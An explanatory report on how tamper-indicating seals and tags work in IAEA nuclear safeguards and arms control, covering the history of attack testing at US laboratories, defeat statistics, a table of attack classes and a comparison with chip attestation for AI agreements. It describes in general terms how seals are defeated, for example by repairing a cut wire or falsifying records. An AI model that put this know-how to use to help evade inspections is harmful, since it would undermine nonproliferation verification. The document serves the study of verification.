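# Lessons from the defeat of tamper-indicating seals and tags in nuclear safeguards

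## What seals, tags and chip attestation are for

A tamper-indicating seal is a device that shows whether anyone has opened the container, door or cabinet it closes. People have used seals for at least 7,000 years, on jars and tombs and later on letters and railway wagons, according to Johnston's *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006). Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required since 1970. IAEA inspectors fit seals to containers of uranium and plutonium and to equipment they leave on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, along with over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

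An inspector can measure how much plutonium a container holds, but she cannot stay beside it until her next visit. When she returns, she can trust the old measurement only as much as she trusts that nobody has tampered with the container since. She could measure everything again, but that takes instruments, time and access, and some items are very hard to reach once the operator has put them into storage. A seal lets her check for tampering with less effort, provided its evidence is sound.

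### Seals, tags and defeats

A lock delays an intruder. An alarm reports the intrusion at once, which helps only if guards are near enough to respond. Johnston and Garcia point out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal leaves a record of the entry, which is useless until somebody inspects the seal. Both men tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where Roger Johnston led the testing team. Because a seal doesn't have to keep anyone out, it can be flimsy. Many seals break easily, but they need to be hard to repair. Johnston objects to the word "tamper-proof" because a seal that nobody could tamper with would hold no evidence of tampering.

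A tag identifies one particular object. It may be an attached device, like a car's licence plate, or a natural feature of the object. A security tag must be hard to copy and hard to "lift", meaning to move to another object without leaving a trace. Bar codes and radio inventory tags are rarely of much use for security because they are generally easy to copy or move, as Johnston notes in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005). Seals and tags depend on each other. A seal without its own identity would be of little use, since a cheat could replace it with a duplicate, and a tag that came off cleanly would identify nothing.

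The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) divides the agency's seals into passive and active ones. A passive seal has no electronics, can be used only once, and is identified by a unique number and markings on its body. One example, which the agency has used since the 1960s, is the metal cap seal, a two-part metal device that closes a loop of wire. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop (often a fibre-optic cable), logs each opening and closing, and protects the log with cryptography.

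Defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it without detection. Defeating a tag means copying or moving it without detection. If someone cuts off a seal and takes the contents, the seal has still done its job, because the inspector will find it damaged or missing at the next visit. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to get past the inspection as well as the hardware, and Johnston and Garcia describe defeating a seal as mainly a matter of fooling people. They also treat defeat as a matter of probability, since crude attacks sometimes go undetected and subtle ones sometimes fail.

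A seal's use protocol covers everything people do with it from purchase to disposal: how they ship and store it, who installs it, what they record, how closely inspectors examine it later, how people are trained, and how they respond to a suspicious mark. Even a good seal gives poor security if the protocol is careless. An adversary might falsify the recorded serial number without touching the seal, or tamper with the seal before anyone installs it. Friendly testers look for such weaknesses in a vulnerability assessment, where they try to find and demonstrate ways to defeat the seal and suggest remedies. The Los Alamos team found a way to defeat every seal it studied. Tests of strength or weather resistance are also useful, but for other purposes.

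### One container, two inspections

IAEA safeguards are based on material accountancy, which means checking declared amounts of nuclear material against records and measurements. This is complemented by containment and surveillance, which uses seals, closed structures and cameras between inspections. A hypothetical can of plutonium oxide powder illustrates how the two methods work together.

Suppose a can in a store holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, according to the operator's ledger. Four such cans would hold 8 kilograms, which the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. At the first inspection, the inspector reads the ledger, weighs the can and measures its radiation, and the results agree with the declared figure. These checks, known as accountancy, cover the contents only on that day. She then passes a wire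 through the lid and body of the can, joins the ends in a numbered seal, records the number, and leaves a camera running over the store.

A month later she comes back. The IAEA defines a sealing system as the containment around the material, the means of applying the seal, and the seal itself, so she has to examine all three. She looks for holes or repairs in the can, because an untouched seal would be worthless if the can had a hole in its base. She then follows the wire and checks the seal's identity and condition. She also reviews the camera's images for movements that the operator did not declare. If she finds nothing wrong, she has continuity of knowledge, meaning assurance that the can is unchanged since she last measured it, and she can carry the figure of 2 kilograms forward without measuring again. The seal does not measure the plutonium, so if her first measurement was wrong, the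 figure she carries forward is wrong too.

Suppose she finds the wire broken. Continuity of knowledge has ended, but nobody has yet shown that plutonium is missing. A worker may have snagged the wire, or the operator may have had to enter in an emergency, in which case the IAEA expects to be told by the fastest means available. As a last resort, the IAEA resolves such anomalies by verifying the material, so the inspector measures the can again.

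If the host has taken the plutonium, put a dummy in its place and restored the seal, the inspector sees no reason to measure, and the 2 kilograms stay in the accounts. A defeated seal is harmful largely because it leads the inspector to skip the measurement that would have exposed the loss.

Even a sound seal can reveal tampering too late. The IAEA estimates that a state with its facilities and processes ready would need one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium oxide into metal weapon components, and one to three months if it started from plutonium in spent reactor fuel. A host that opened the can the day after the first visit could have finished the conversion before the second. The agency considers these times when deciding how often to check, and it can monitor some active seals remotely.

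### Guarding one's own property and inspecting someone else's

Most security equipment helps owners guard their own goods. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, warn against applying the assumptions behind it to treaties. Domestic safeguards protect a state's nuclear material from thieves, terrorists and disloyal employees, while international safeguards test whether the state itself is keeping its promises. In the international case, the party that might cheat is the host, meaning the state or operator that owns the inspected site. Under a bilateral treaty, each state is host at home and inspector abroad.

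Treaty monitoring differs greatly from domestic security because the host owns the container, its contents and the wall on which the camera hangs. The fences and staff that help a domestic guard can help the host hide a violation. An outside thief should never get inside the plant, but the host is always there and spends long periods alone with the inspectors' seals and instruments. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state has a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. This rough figure counts people and money but not skill, and a simple attack may need very few people and little money. Still, designers of treaty seals cannot assume that an attack would be too expensive or too specialised for the host.

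The host may handle the seal as well. A host that fears espionage may forbid foreigners to touch a sensitive container, so its own employees fit the seal while the inspectors watch. The IAEA gives a similar example from ordinary safeguards, in which a state lets facility operators apply the agency's electronic seals to items for shipment. The inspectors also cannot count on keeping their methods secret. A domestic guard force can classify its procedures, but a host has legitimate worries about safety and spying, and may insist on understanding and approving any device that enters its plant.

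Domestic nuclear security and treaty monitoring also differ in their penalties and response times. A thief who breaks into a nuclear store risks prison or death. Officials who violate a treaty on their government's orders face little personal danger, and the government may avoid sanctions by stalling or bargaining. Domestic guards respond within seconds or minutes, while evidence of a treaty violation may surface only months later and is then analyzed at length before anyone acts.

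Johnston and Maerli argue mostly from the logic of the two situations and from their own experience, and they offer few measurements. But when staff at US national laboratories said they had modified domestic seals, including the metal cap seal, before the IAEA adopted them, Johnston's team examined the seals and found the changes very minor. The seals' record in domestic use is therefore weak evidence that they are adequate for treaty work, though this doesn't prove them inadequate.

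### Missed tampering and false accusations

An inspector who examines a seal must decide whether it shows evidence of tampering. She can err by accepting a seal that someone has defeated (a Type II error) or by alleging tampering that never happened (a Type I error).

Honest handling and attacks both leave scratches on a seal, so lowering the rate of one error usually raises the rate of the other. If the inspector treats every scratch as suspicious, she will catch more attackers but also accuse more innocent hosts. Reacting only to gross damage would spare the innocent but miss careful attackers. To reduce both errors, she needs better information, such as a photograph of the same seal taken on the day she fitted it, which makes ordinary wear easier to tell from an attack.

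The numbers make false accusations a serious matter. For its statistical tests of nuclear material the IAEA generally keeps the false alarm probability very low, at around 1 percent. If inspectors checked each of 23,000 seals once at that same rate, they would raise about 230 unfounded alarms. Suppose that hosts had really attacked five of the seals and that the inspectors caught four. Fewer than one alarm in fifty would then be genuine, and every one of them would concern a government. (The five attacks are invented for the arithmetic, and the 1 percent is not a measured rate for seals.)

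How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the inspector can do next. Johnston and Garcia judge false alarms and missed tampering about equally undesirable in most uses of seals, but they accept a high rate of false alarms where people can cheaply discard a suspect item or settle the question reliably by forensic examination. In safeguards, inspectors can settle it by measuring the material again. An inspector who can easily open the container to do this may follow up every doubtful scratch, while one who can't will feel pressure to let the scratch pass. Johnston and Maerli also expect the diplomatic quarrel that follows an accusation to raise the demand for clear evidence, which means more missed tampering.

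Experiments do not easily reveal how often inspectors err in daily work. Johnston describes a trial in which volunteers tried to tell genuine impressions of clay seals from counterfeits. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they tended to call far too many impressions fake, although they had been told that counterfeits were a small minority. People who know they are being tested look for tampering. An inspector at the end of a long day of intact seals probably errs more often by missing it. Wherever she sets her threshold, some chance of undetected cheating remains after she has applied every available measure, and this is the residual risk.

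### Attestation by chips

Some plans for AI agreements would have chips report on their own use, such as how much computation a training run consumed or where the chips are (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). These reports would rest on attestation, in which a chip makes a statement about its identity and state and signs it with a secret key held inside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how this works in Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the silicon, where only one security processor on the chip can read it. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the later steps. When the chip starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, and signs the public half of it with the identity key. The party checking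 the chip receives a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains measurements of the chip's state and a one-time number, which guards against the reuse of an old report. The checking party then follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer, checks that none has been withdrawn, and verifies the report's signature.

Attestation, like a numbered seal, lets a distant party rely on a small device in the host's hands to learn about something it cannot watch. The secret key serves as a tag, and a far better one than a basic serial number, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates as not robust against an adversary. The measurements work somewhat like the body of a seal, since altered firmware should produce an altered report. A host that extracted the key could sign false reports that pass every check, much as a perfect counterfeit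 seal would. But a seal is meant to leave lasting evidence that someone opened it, and a valid signature is no evidence that the chip's package is still intact. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model leaves sophisticated physical attacks on the chip out of scope, on the ground that they are difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, but a host with a state's laboratories can accept ruining many chips. The checking party must also trust the manufacturer's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that the signed report does not establish where the machine is.

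## Early safeguards seals and arms-control tags, 1960s to 1980s

When the IAEA began inspecting small research reactors in the early 1960s, it had little equipment for containment and surveillance, so it tried seals already on sale. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* reports that by the autumn of 1966 its inspectors were using a seal made for the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed ways of soldering the seal to make tampering harder. It became the metal cap seal, which was still the agency's most widely used seal forty years later. Later devices were more sophisticated, but their security also depended on assumptions about what a host could not copy, repair or reach.

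### Metal cap and adhesive seals

To close a metal cap seal, the inspector passes a wire through the item, knots it inside the seal's body and snaps the cap onto the base. The cap and base are then supposed to be impossible to separate without visible damage. Because the knot is inside, opening the loop requires cutting the wire.

Random scratches on the inner surface of the cap identify the seal, and IAEA staff photograph them before an inspector fits it. According to the IAEA, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure at a later visit, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the scratches with the earlier image. A host that substituted a new seal would have to reproduce marks that it could not easily see without opening the old one.

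The seal is small and tough, and it is quick to fit, which limits the inspector's radiation dose. Staff at headquarters can examine every returned seal with better instruments than she could carry. But she leaves the site without knowing whether the seal she removed was genuine, so she may have put a new seal on a container that someone has already emptied.

The scratches identify the cap but not the wire, so a host could defeat the seal by cutting the wire and rejoining it unnoticed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) lists research into an instrument for detecting such repairs, which suggests that inspectors could not always find them by eye. The IAEA is now replacing the metal cap seal with one that inspectors can check on site.

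Adhesive seals came into use in the decade after 1967. Their material is meant to show damage when someone peels it off and to be impossible to stick back down. The IAEA uses them for 24 hours or less, for example while an inspector is partway through a job. This limit also adds protection, because a host has at most a day to work on the seal.

### Fibre-optic and electronic seals

Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the COBRA seal between 1977 and 1986. It has a plastic body and a loop made of many plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the fibres at random. She shines light into the ends of the loop and photographs the pattern of bright and dark fibres. At each later visit she photographs the pattern again, and a reader compares the new picture with the first.

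The pattern of light in a COBRA seal both identifies the seal and shows whether it is intact. To hide tampering, a host would have to either repair the broken loop so that light followed the same path through the same strands, or fit a new seal that reproduced the original's random cut. The COBRA needs no power and can stay in place for years, and inspectors can check it on the spot. However, radiation can degrade it, and it takes longer to fit than a wire seal.

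The VACOSS seal, short for Variable Coding Seal System, suits doors and containers that operators must open often. Engineers at the Jülich research centre in Germany conceived it in the 1970s, but the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, put it into service only after 1990. A battery-powered unit sends a pulse of light through a fibre-optic loop four times a second. If the light does not arrive, the unit records the date and time and how long the loop stays open. An inspector connects a small computer to read the log, and electronic codes identify the seal.

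Operators can open and close a VACOSS seal as often as they need, so an opening is not suspicious in itself. The inspector compares the seal's log with what the operator has declared. Some plants linked the seal to a video camera, which allowed their own staff to attach and detach the seal without an inspector present.

The seal works only if the host cannot bypass the light path, alter the log or learn the codes. A switch therefore records any opening of the housing as tampering, including legitimate openings to change the batteries, which last 18 months. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the makers embedded the electronics in epoxy and ceramic particles that block X-rays, to hinder reverse engineering. The designers had thus considered a host that would take the seal to a laboratory, though this does not establish that epoxy would stop a well-equipped one.

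### Ultrasonic seals for spent fuel

Reactor operators store spent fuel under several metres of water, where an inspector cannot handle a wire loop or look closely at a seal. Inspectors can use ultrasonic seals there instead. One such seal, the ultrasonic sealing bolt, closes a shipping or storage container of spent fuel. The inspector lowers a reading device onto the bolt, sends ultrasonic pulses through it, and stores the pattern of reflections. If a later reading does not match the stored pattern, the bolt has changed or someone has replaced it.

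The ARC seal, a related Canadian design, contains a randomly oriented coil of wire that produces the reflections. Inspectors use it on stacks of spent fuel from CANDU reactors, a Canadian type that is refueled while running. The seal's designers relied on the difficulty of building a second object with the same internal echoes.

Sandia and the European Commission's research centre at Ispra each built an ultrasonic sealing system for fuel assemblies in the late 1970s or early 1980s. They tested the two systems together at the Kahl experimental reactor in Germany, and Richter calls the results successful. He does not mention any attempt to defeat the seals, so the trial is evidence that they worked under water but little evidence that they could resist a host determined to tamper with them.

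All these seals also depend on a sound container, but Smartt and Gastelum (2015) observe in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* that researchers have paid more attention to seals than to the enclosures they close. The IAEA specifies its own instrument cabinets, but plant operators usually choose the containers that hold the nuclear material.

### How many seals the IAEA used

Around 2006 the IAEA fielded some 30,000 passive seals a year, about 2,000 active ones and 300 to 500 designed for special applications. Richter breaks the totals down by type:

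| Seal | Quantity around 2006 | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | 18,000 a year | Containers, cabinets and IAEA equipment |
| Adhesive | 12,000 a year | Temporary sealing, up to 24 hours |
| Sample vial container | 1,500 a year | Liquid samples of nuclear material |
| COBRA | 1,200 a year | Long-term sealing with checks on site |
| VACOSS | about 1,500 in use | Items opened often, and remote monitoring |
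| ARC | about 200 in use | Spent fuel under water |

More than half of the passive seals were thus of a design that the agency had first used in 1966. Over a third were adhesive seals that protected something for a day at most. The number of active seals understates how much they were used, because inspectors could reuse them but used up a metal cap seal at every check. Metal cap seals were still common in 2020, when the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* reported that over 15,000 were distributed and verified each year.

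### Tags for counting missiles

While the IAEA was sealing containers, American arms-control specialists were looking for a way to count weapons. Satellites could count missile silos, but by the 1980s both superpowers were turning to mobile missiles, which move around and are often out of sight. Suppose inspectors found thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at another in June and fifty at a third in December. They could not tell whether the total had ever exceeded a treaty limit, because missiles might have moved between sites and been counted more than once.

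*Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) proposed making exactly as many tags as a treaty allowed missiles and attaching one to each permitted missile. This turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged missiles, so a single missile without a valid tag is evidence of a violation. Garwin had already written about tagging in a 1980 report, and Fetter had applied it to mobile missiles in 1987.

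They calculated the odds of catching a state that hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding any missile in the part they search. Four inspections a year would then have an 80 percent chance of exposing the violation within two years, however many legal missiles there were.

A tag probably could not stay on a missile for aerodynamic reasons, so Fetter and Garwin suggested tagging the canister in which the missile travels. The canister would also need a seal, or the host could move illegal missiles through it one after another. For nuclear cruise missiles, which are small and look almost the same as conventional ones, they wanted closer inspection at repair depots and perhaps a tag that could detect nuclear material nearby. They also imagined a transmitter on each missile submarine. When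 challenged, the crew would surface within two days and switch it on to prove that the submarine was outside a forbidden zone.

*Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) names three kinds of cheating that tags must resist: counterfeiting, spoofing and swapping. Spoofing means making the reader register a valid tag where there is none, for instance by relaying signals from a real tag elsewhere. The chapter also shows how much detection depends on tags being hard to copy. In its example, a host with 20,000 legal tanks spread over 50 sites adds 10 percent more. If the tags are only painted numbers, the host can repeat legal numbers on the extra tanks, and inspectors will notice only if they see the same number twice. Checking a tenth of the tanks at two sites each week, they would have a 1.4 percent chance of catching the host in any one week and about an even chance over a year. If nobody can copy the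 tags, one inspection at one site has a 98 percent chance of finding an untagged tank.

If the host learned to copy the supposedly unique tags, the odds of detection would fall towards those for painted numbers. The 98 percent also assumes that the extra tanks stand among the legal ones and that the host admits the inspectors. Fetter and Garwin doubted that a cheat would do so. They expected excuses and delays, which would leave the inspecting state to act on suspicious behaviour instead of a captured weapon. Tags would not reveal a hidden stockpile, but they would stop the host from repairing the hidden weapons at declared depots.

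Another option was an electronic tag that holds a list of secret numbers and erases each one after reporting it. Fetter and Garwin saw that how much protection these tags need depends on whether they all hold the same secrets. A host that destroys a tag to read its secrets gains little if each tag has its own, because inspectors will find that tag missing or broken. If the tags are identical, the host can destroy a few and use their secrets to counterfeit the rest. The secrets in identical tags must therefore stay unreadable even to a host willing to destroy the tags. States might still prefer identical tags, since unique ones would let the other side trace the movements of individual weapons.

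### The reflective particle tag

Sandia's main candidate for missiles was the reflective particle tag. It was based on principles by Don Bauder, who began the work at Sandia. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) sets out these principles. A forger with the same technology can duplicate anything made to a specified design, as counterfeit credit-card holograms from Hong Kong had recently shown. Forgers can also copy surface features and flat patterns, however complicated. A random three-dimensional pattern is the hardest thing to copy.

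The tag consists of crushed crystals of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron oxide, in a clear plastic that the inspector daubs onto the missile casing and leaves to harden. Under a small lamp, the crystal faces at the right angle reflect light to the camera, and the picture looks like a starry sky. If the lamp moves, other faces light up. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) reports that the version Sandia prepared for treaty use took images from 20 light angles. A forger would have to place thousands of particles at the right position and tilt.

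At the next inspection, the reader had to sit within about a millimetre of its earlier position, or the reflections would change too much. A computer removed the background from the new image, aligned it with the old one and subtracted one from the other. If little light was left over, the tag was the same. Sandia also tried instant photographs, which experienced inspectors could match reliably by eye. But they could not see the slight displacements in a careful counterfeit, so detecting one required the computer. The inspector also examined the tag under a microscope to confirm that the light came from real particles and that nobody had disturbed the plastic.

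To prevent swapping, the adhesive had to grip so firmly that peeling the tag off would break it into small pieces. The adhesive also held the particles, so moving the tag would disturb their pattern. Sandia later put hematite into the bodies of COBRA seals for similar reasons.

The designers assumed a much stronger opponent than the makers of a tax seal had needed to. Tolk writes that an adversary might spend several million dollars on each tag and have it to himself for years. Fuller (2006), in *US START TID Development Program*, recalls that US technologists assumed the Soviet side had an unlimited budget and full knowledge of how the tags worked, with no hidden features. Fetter and Garwin had favoured some secrecy. They suggested adding subtle features, such as altered isotopes, so that a forger could never be sure of having copied everything. Inspectors could check these features by recovering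 a few tags for laboratory analysis. Without hidden features, security depended entirely on the randomness of the pattern and the strength of the bond.

### Attack tests before 1990

The public record of attempts to defeat seals and tags before 1990 is thin. The clearest case is the defeat of the first version of Sandia's tag. According to Fuller, who managed tag research for the US Department of Energy from 1990 to 1992, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defeated it in about 1988 or 1989, working quietly for the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed forces. Fuller does not say whether the testers copied the tag or moved it, or how long they needed. His account is a set of slides from 2006 about events before he took charge, so it is good evidence that the defeat happened but poor evidence of how serious it was.

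After this embarrassment, the department made attack testing routine, with one laboratory developing each method and another trying to defeat it. Livermore attacked an improved particle tag, and Idaho National Engineering Laboratory attacked Sandia's Python, a fibre-optic loop seal. Hill and colleagues describe the improved tag as less susceptible to tampering, which is consistent with Fuller's account. In 1992 Tolk wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed particle tag. That is compatible with the earlier defeat if Livermore moved the tag instead of copying it, or if the first version was not properly designed. Either way, the tag needed testing by outsiders, however confident the laboratory was in its design.

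There is even less evidence about the IAEA's own seals. Richter's decade-by-decade account of the agency's equipment reports no attempt to defeat a seal in those years, although Brookhaven's soldering shows that somebody had worried about the original design. Some results may have stayed secret. Fuller notes that the US government classified much of the tag work, especially the successful attacks. The lack of published defeats from this period is therefore weak evidence that the seals were strong. Fetter and Garwin had suggested a more open approach, in which the inspecting state would offer a prize to any citizen who could defeat the protection against counterfeiting before the treaty adopted it.

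### What the treaties adopted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated whole classes of missiles, so a single sighting of a banned missile would be enough to show a violation, and inspectors did not need tags to enforce a count. They watched factory gates instead. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes a system of sensors around a plant for checking how many missiles left it.

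The American tags were intended for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited the number of weapons. US officials demonstrated the particle tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989. By 1992 the government had spent about $30 million on tags over six years, and its reviewers had accepted two methods, the particle tag and an ultrasonic reading of the natural structure inside a missile's casing, which needed no attached device. Fuller recalls that both were ready for deployment, but Hill and colleagues report that in their tests the ultrasonic method too often judged two readings of the same spot to be from different objects. In treaty use, this would have meant false accusations, and the method's developers recommended shelving it.

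START, signed on 31 July 1991, used neither. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number that the inspected state applies with its own technology. The rule covered only missiles for mobile launchers. Existing missiles carried the number on their canisters. Missiles that left the factory after signature carried one number on the canister and another on the first stage, and the inspected state had to declare which numbers belonged together. Inspectors could read the numbers at a place their escort chose. If a number was out of view, the inspected state would duplicate it on a visible surface.

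By Fetter and Garwin's reasoning, such numbers are close to painted ones. Inspectors can compare them with a declared list, but nothing in the number itself would prevent the host from using it twice. The treaty partly made up for this by requiring the host to give resident monitors at the factory each new missile's number before the missile passed through the gate.

Fuller thinks it plausible that one or both governments found the advanced tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that Washington simply wanted the treaty finished. Hosts had reason to be wary of foreign devices on their missiles, and this concern led Sandia to propose the "buddy tag" in the early 1990s. As *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* explains, this tag is never attached to the weapon, and at a short-notice inspection the host must show that it has a tag for every weapon. The New START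 treaty of 2010 still used identifiers on the weapons themselves and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, extended them to every missile, launcher and bomber it covered.

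## The Los Alamos seal tests, 1990s to 2006

Few people had published attempts to defeat a seal when Roger Johnston became head of the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos in 1992. Over the next fourteen years his team attacked a growing collection of seals and found a way to defeat every one.

By 2005 the team had worked for more than two dozen government agencies and private companies. Its members included physicists, an artist, an industrial psychologist and a former car-body repairman. Johnston describes a routine in which the testers first found out how people actually used a seal, since managers and manufacturers often had an unrealistic picture. They then handled the seal and brainstormed attacks, with no criticism allowed, even of absurd ideas. Next they picked out the promising attacks, developed them and looked for countermeasures. The routine was supposed to end with rigorous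 tests of both, but clients rarely wanted to pay for these.

### From 79 seals to 244

The first large study covered 79 seals without electronics. Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995) reported in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* that they had learned to defeat all of them with quick, low-tech methods. Some of the seals were used or being considered for nuclear security, arms control and nuclear material accounting.

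Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, extended the work to 94 seals. The largest groups were 28 adhesive tapes and 18 metal cable seals, and only three seals were electronic. The team demonstrated 132 defeats, one to three per seal. A single practised attacker needed 4.3 minutes on average. The quickest defeat took three seconds and the slowest took 125 minutes.

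Johnston and Garcia called an attack low-tech if it used fairly cheap tools and supplies that anyone could buy. They also allowed the attacker to use a machine shop and any help that a manufacturer would give the public. Some attacks required an artisan's manual skill, but many did not. One person could carry the equipment for any of them, sometimes in a trouser pocket.

The 1997 Los Alamos National Laboratory press release *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* rounded the average to four minutes. It added that most of the attacks involved opening the seal, closing it again and repairing the damage, and that the IAEA had asked the team to consult.

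By the time Johnston (2001) published *Tamper-Indicating Seals for Nuclear Disarmament and Hazardous Waste Management*, the collection had grown to 120 seals. The average attack took less than five minutes for all seals, and less than eight minutes for those in use by the American or foreign nuclear industries. Nuclear seals may therefore have been somewhat harder to defeat than the rest, but the comparison is rough because a few attacks lasting up to two hours can raise an average considerably.

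*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 designs. The last and best-known figures, from 2006, cover 393 attacks on 244 designs. Half of the designs had what Johnston considered critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

| Published | Designs | Defeats shown | Attack time | Cost of tools and supplies | Time to devise an attack |
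|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 79 | at least one each | not given | not given | not given |
| 1996 | 94 | 132 | mean 4.3 min | mean $56 | not given |
| 2002–2003 | 198 | 289 | mean 3.9 min, median 1.4 min | mean $126, median $8 | mean 6.1 hours, median 36 min |
| 2006 | 244 | 393 | mean 1.4 min, median 43 s | mean $78, median $5 | mean 2.3 hours, median 12 min |

A few slow or expensive attacks raise the means well above the medians. One person could defeat most of the 244 designs within about two minutes each, and all of them within about half an hour each. Once the attacker had the tools, repeating the attack on another seal of the same kind cost an average of 62 cents. Attackers often devised an attack quickly but could take much longer to become good at it.

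### Why the published figures differ

The 2006 average of 1.4 minutes is about a third of the four-minute figure that circulated in the 1990s. Adding easier seals cannot by itself explain the drop if the 393 attacks include the earlier 289. *Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) gave an average of 3.9 minutes for those 289, or about 1,130 minutes in total. Even if each of the 104 later attacks had taken no time, the average would have fallen only to 2.9 minutes.

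The team must have measured something differently or become faster at its old attacks. It may have averaged only the quickest attack on each design, and it may also have timed less of each attack. A slide note in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) defines attack time as the time spent at the container, whereas the 1996 paper counted the time one person needed to complete the attack. The falling averages are therefore not evidence that seals became weaker.

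The count of nuclear seals also changed. In 2003 the team reported that at least 16 percent of its 198 designs, or about 32, were in nuclear use or under serious consideration for it. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) reported "at least 20" in current nuclear use, and a year later the number was 46. The team did not explain the change, but it may have tested more nuclear seals in between or counted more loosely.

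These studies drew on one growing collection of seals, so they do not confirm each other independently. The 94 seals included the earlier 79. An abstract of the 2002 report describes its 198 seals as "additional", but 94 plus 198 is 292, more than the 244 the team later gave as its total.

The team later moved to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Argonne's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* repeats the figures for 244 designs but reports as many as eight attacks on a single seal, where Johnston had reported as many as six. Argonne's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012) puts the team's experience at well over 1,000 devices, systems and programmes. That total includes locks, voting machines and medical devices, so it isn't comparable with the 244 seals.

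### Price and electronics

The price of a seal was only weakly related to how long it took to defeat, although the testers had expected expensive seals to last longer. The correlation coefficient between price and defeat time was 0.08 in 1996, 0.12 in 2003 and 0.10 in 2006. A coefficient of 1 would mean that defeat time rose in a perfectly straight line with price, and 0 would mean there was no such trend. On average, each extra dollar in price added 0.3 seconds to the attack, so a seal that cost $100 more would have taken half a minute longer to defeat.

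This result relies on a straight-line fit, which a few expensive designs can largely determine because the most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Time is also only one measure of difficulty. In the 1996 data, the attacker's costs rose by about 50 cents for each additional dollar in the seal's price (a correlation of 0.31), though a state would hardly notice the extra cost.

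Electronic seals did no better. Johnston says this is because they have more parts to attack and because inspectors trust the electronic reader too much. If the reader accepts a seal, inspectors tend to believe it even when the seal shows obvious physical signs of tampering. In his 2001 article, he argued that a sophisticated seal can outperform a simple one only if its users put more work into it, and that many users buy such seals to do less work.

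However, only three of the 94 designs and six of the 198 were electronic. The team had ideas for attacking four more electronic seals but had not yet demonstrated those attacks in 2003. None of the electronic seals it finished testing needed a sophisticated attack, which is informative, but so few designs can't establish how electronic seals compare with mechanical ones in general.

Johnston and colleagues also found two kinds of electronic tags easy to copy or move: radio tags and contact memory buttons, which are small chips that a reader identifies by touch. They could also fool the readers of both without copying the tag. They were worried because people at nuclear sites had introduced the buttons for stocktaking and then begun to describe the same system as surveillance.

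### Classes of attack

The team counted at least 105 ways to attack a seal and sorted most of them into ten classes. The attacks span the whole use protocol, from the factory to the inspector's report.

| Stage | Class | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | Backdoor | The seal has a hidden defect from the start |
| Before fitting | Replication | A duplicate comes out of the genuine factory |
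| During fitting | Sabotage of the sealing process | The seal never properly secures the container |
| In place | Picking | The seal opens without damage |
| In place | Unsealing | The seal is damaged, but the damage is repaired or hidden |
| In place | Counterfeiting | A fake from outside the factory replaces the seal |
| In place | Electronic attack | The seal's sensors, power or stored data stop giving a true record |
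| At inspection | Attack on the reader | The reader accepts a seal that it should reject |
| At inspection | Tampering with data | False records or reports make the seal appear to be in order |
| Any stage | Failure mode | The attacker provokes or waits for a mistake and exploits it |

The Los Alamos results suggest that the designers of the reflective particle tag were too narrowly worried about an opponent who would spend millions of dollars on a perfect copy. Johnston notes that a fake usually has to match only a seal's superficial appearance and apparent performance. An attacker also need not attack the feature that the designer worked hardest to protect. A random pattern of crystals, for instance, does not protect against a false entry in the records.

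Attacks during fitting are a particular concern when the host's own employees fit the seal. Johnston and colleagues wrote in 2005 that few seals, if any, were designed for cases where the person fitting or removing them might want to cheat.

### How close an inspection a defeat survives

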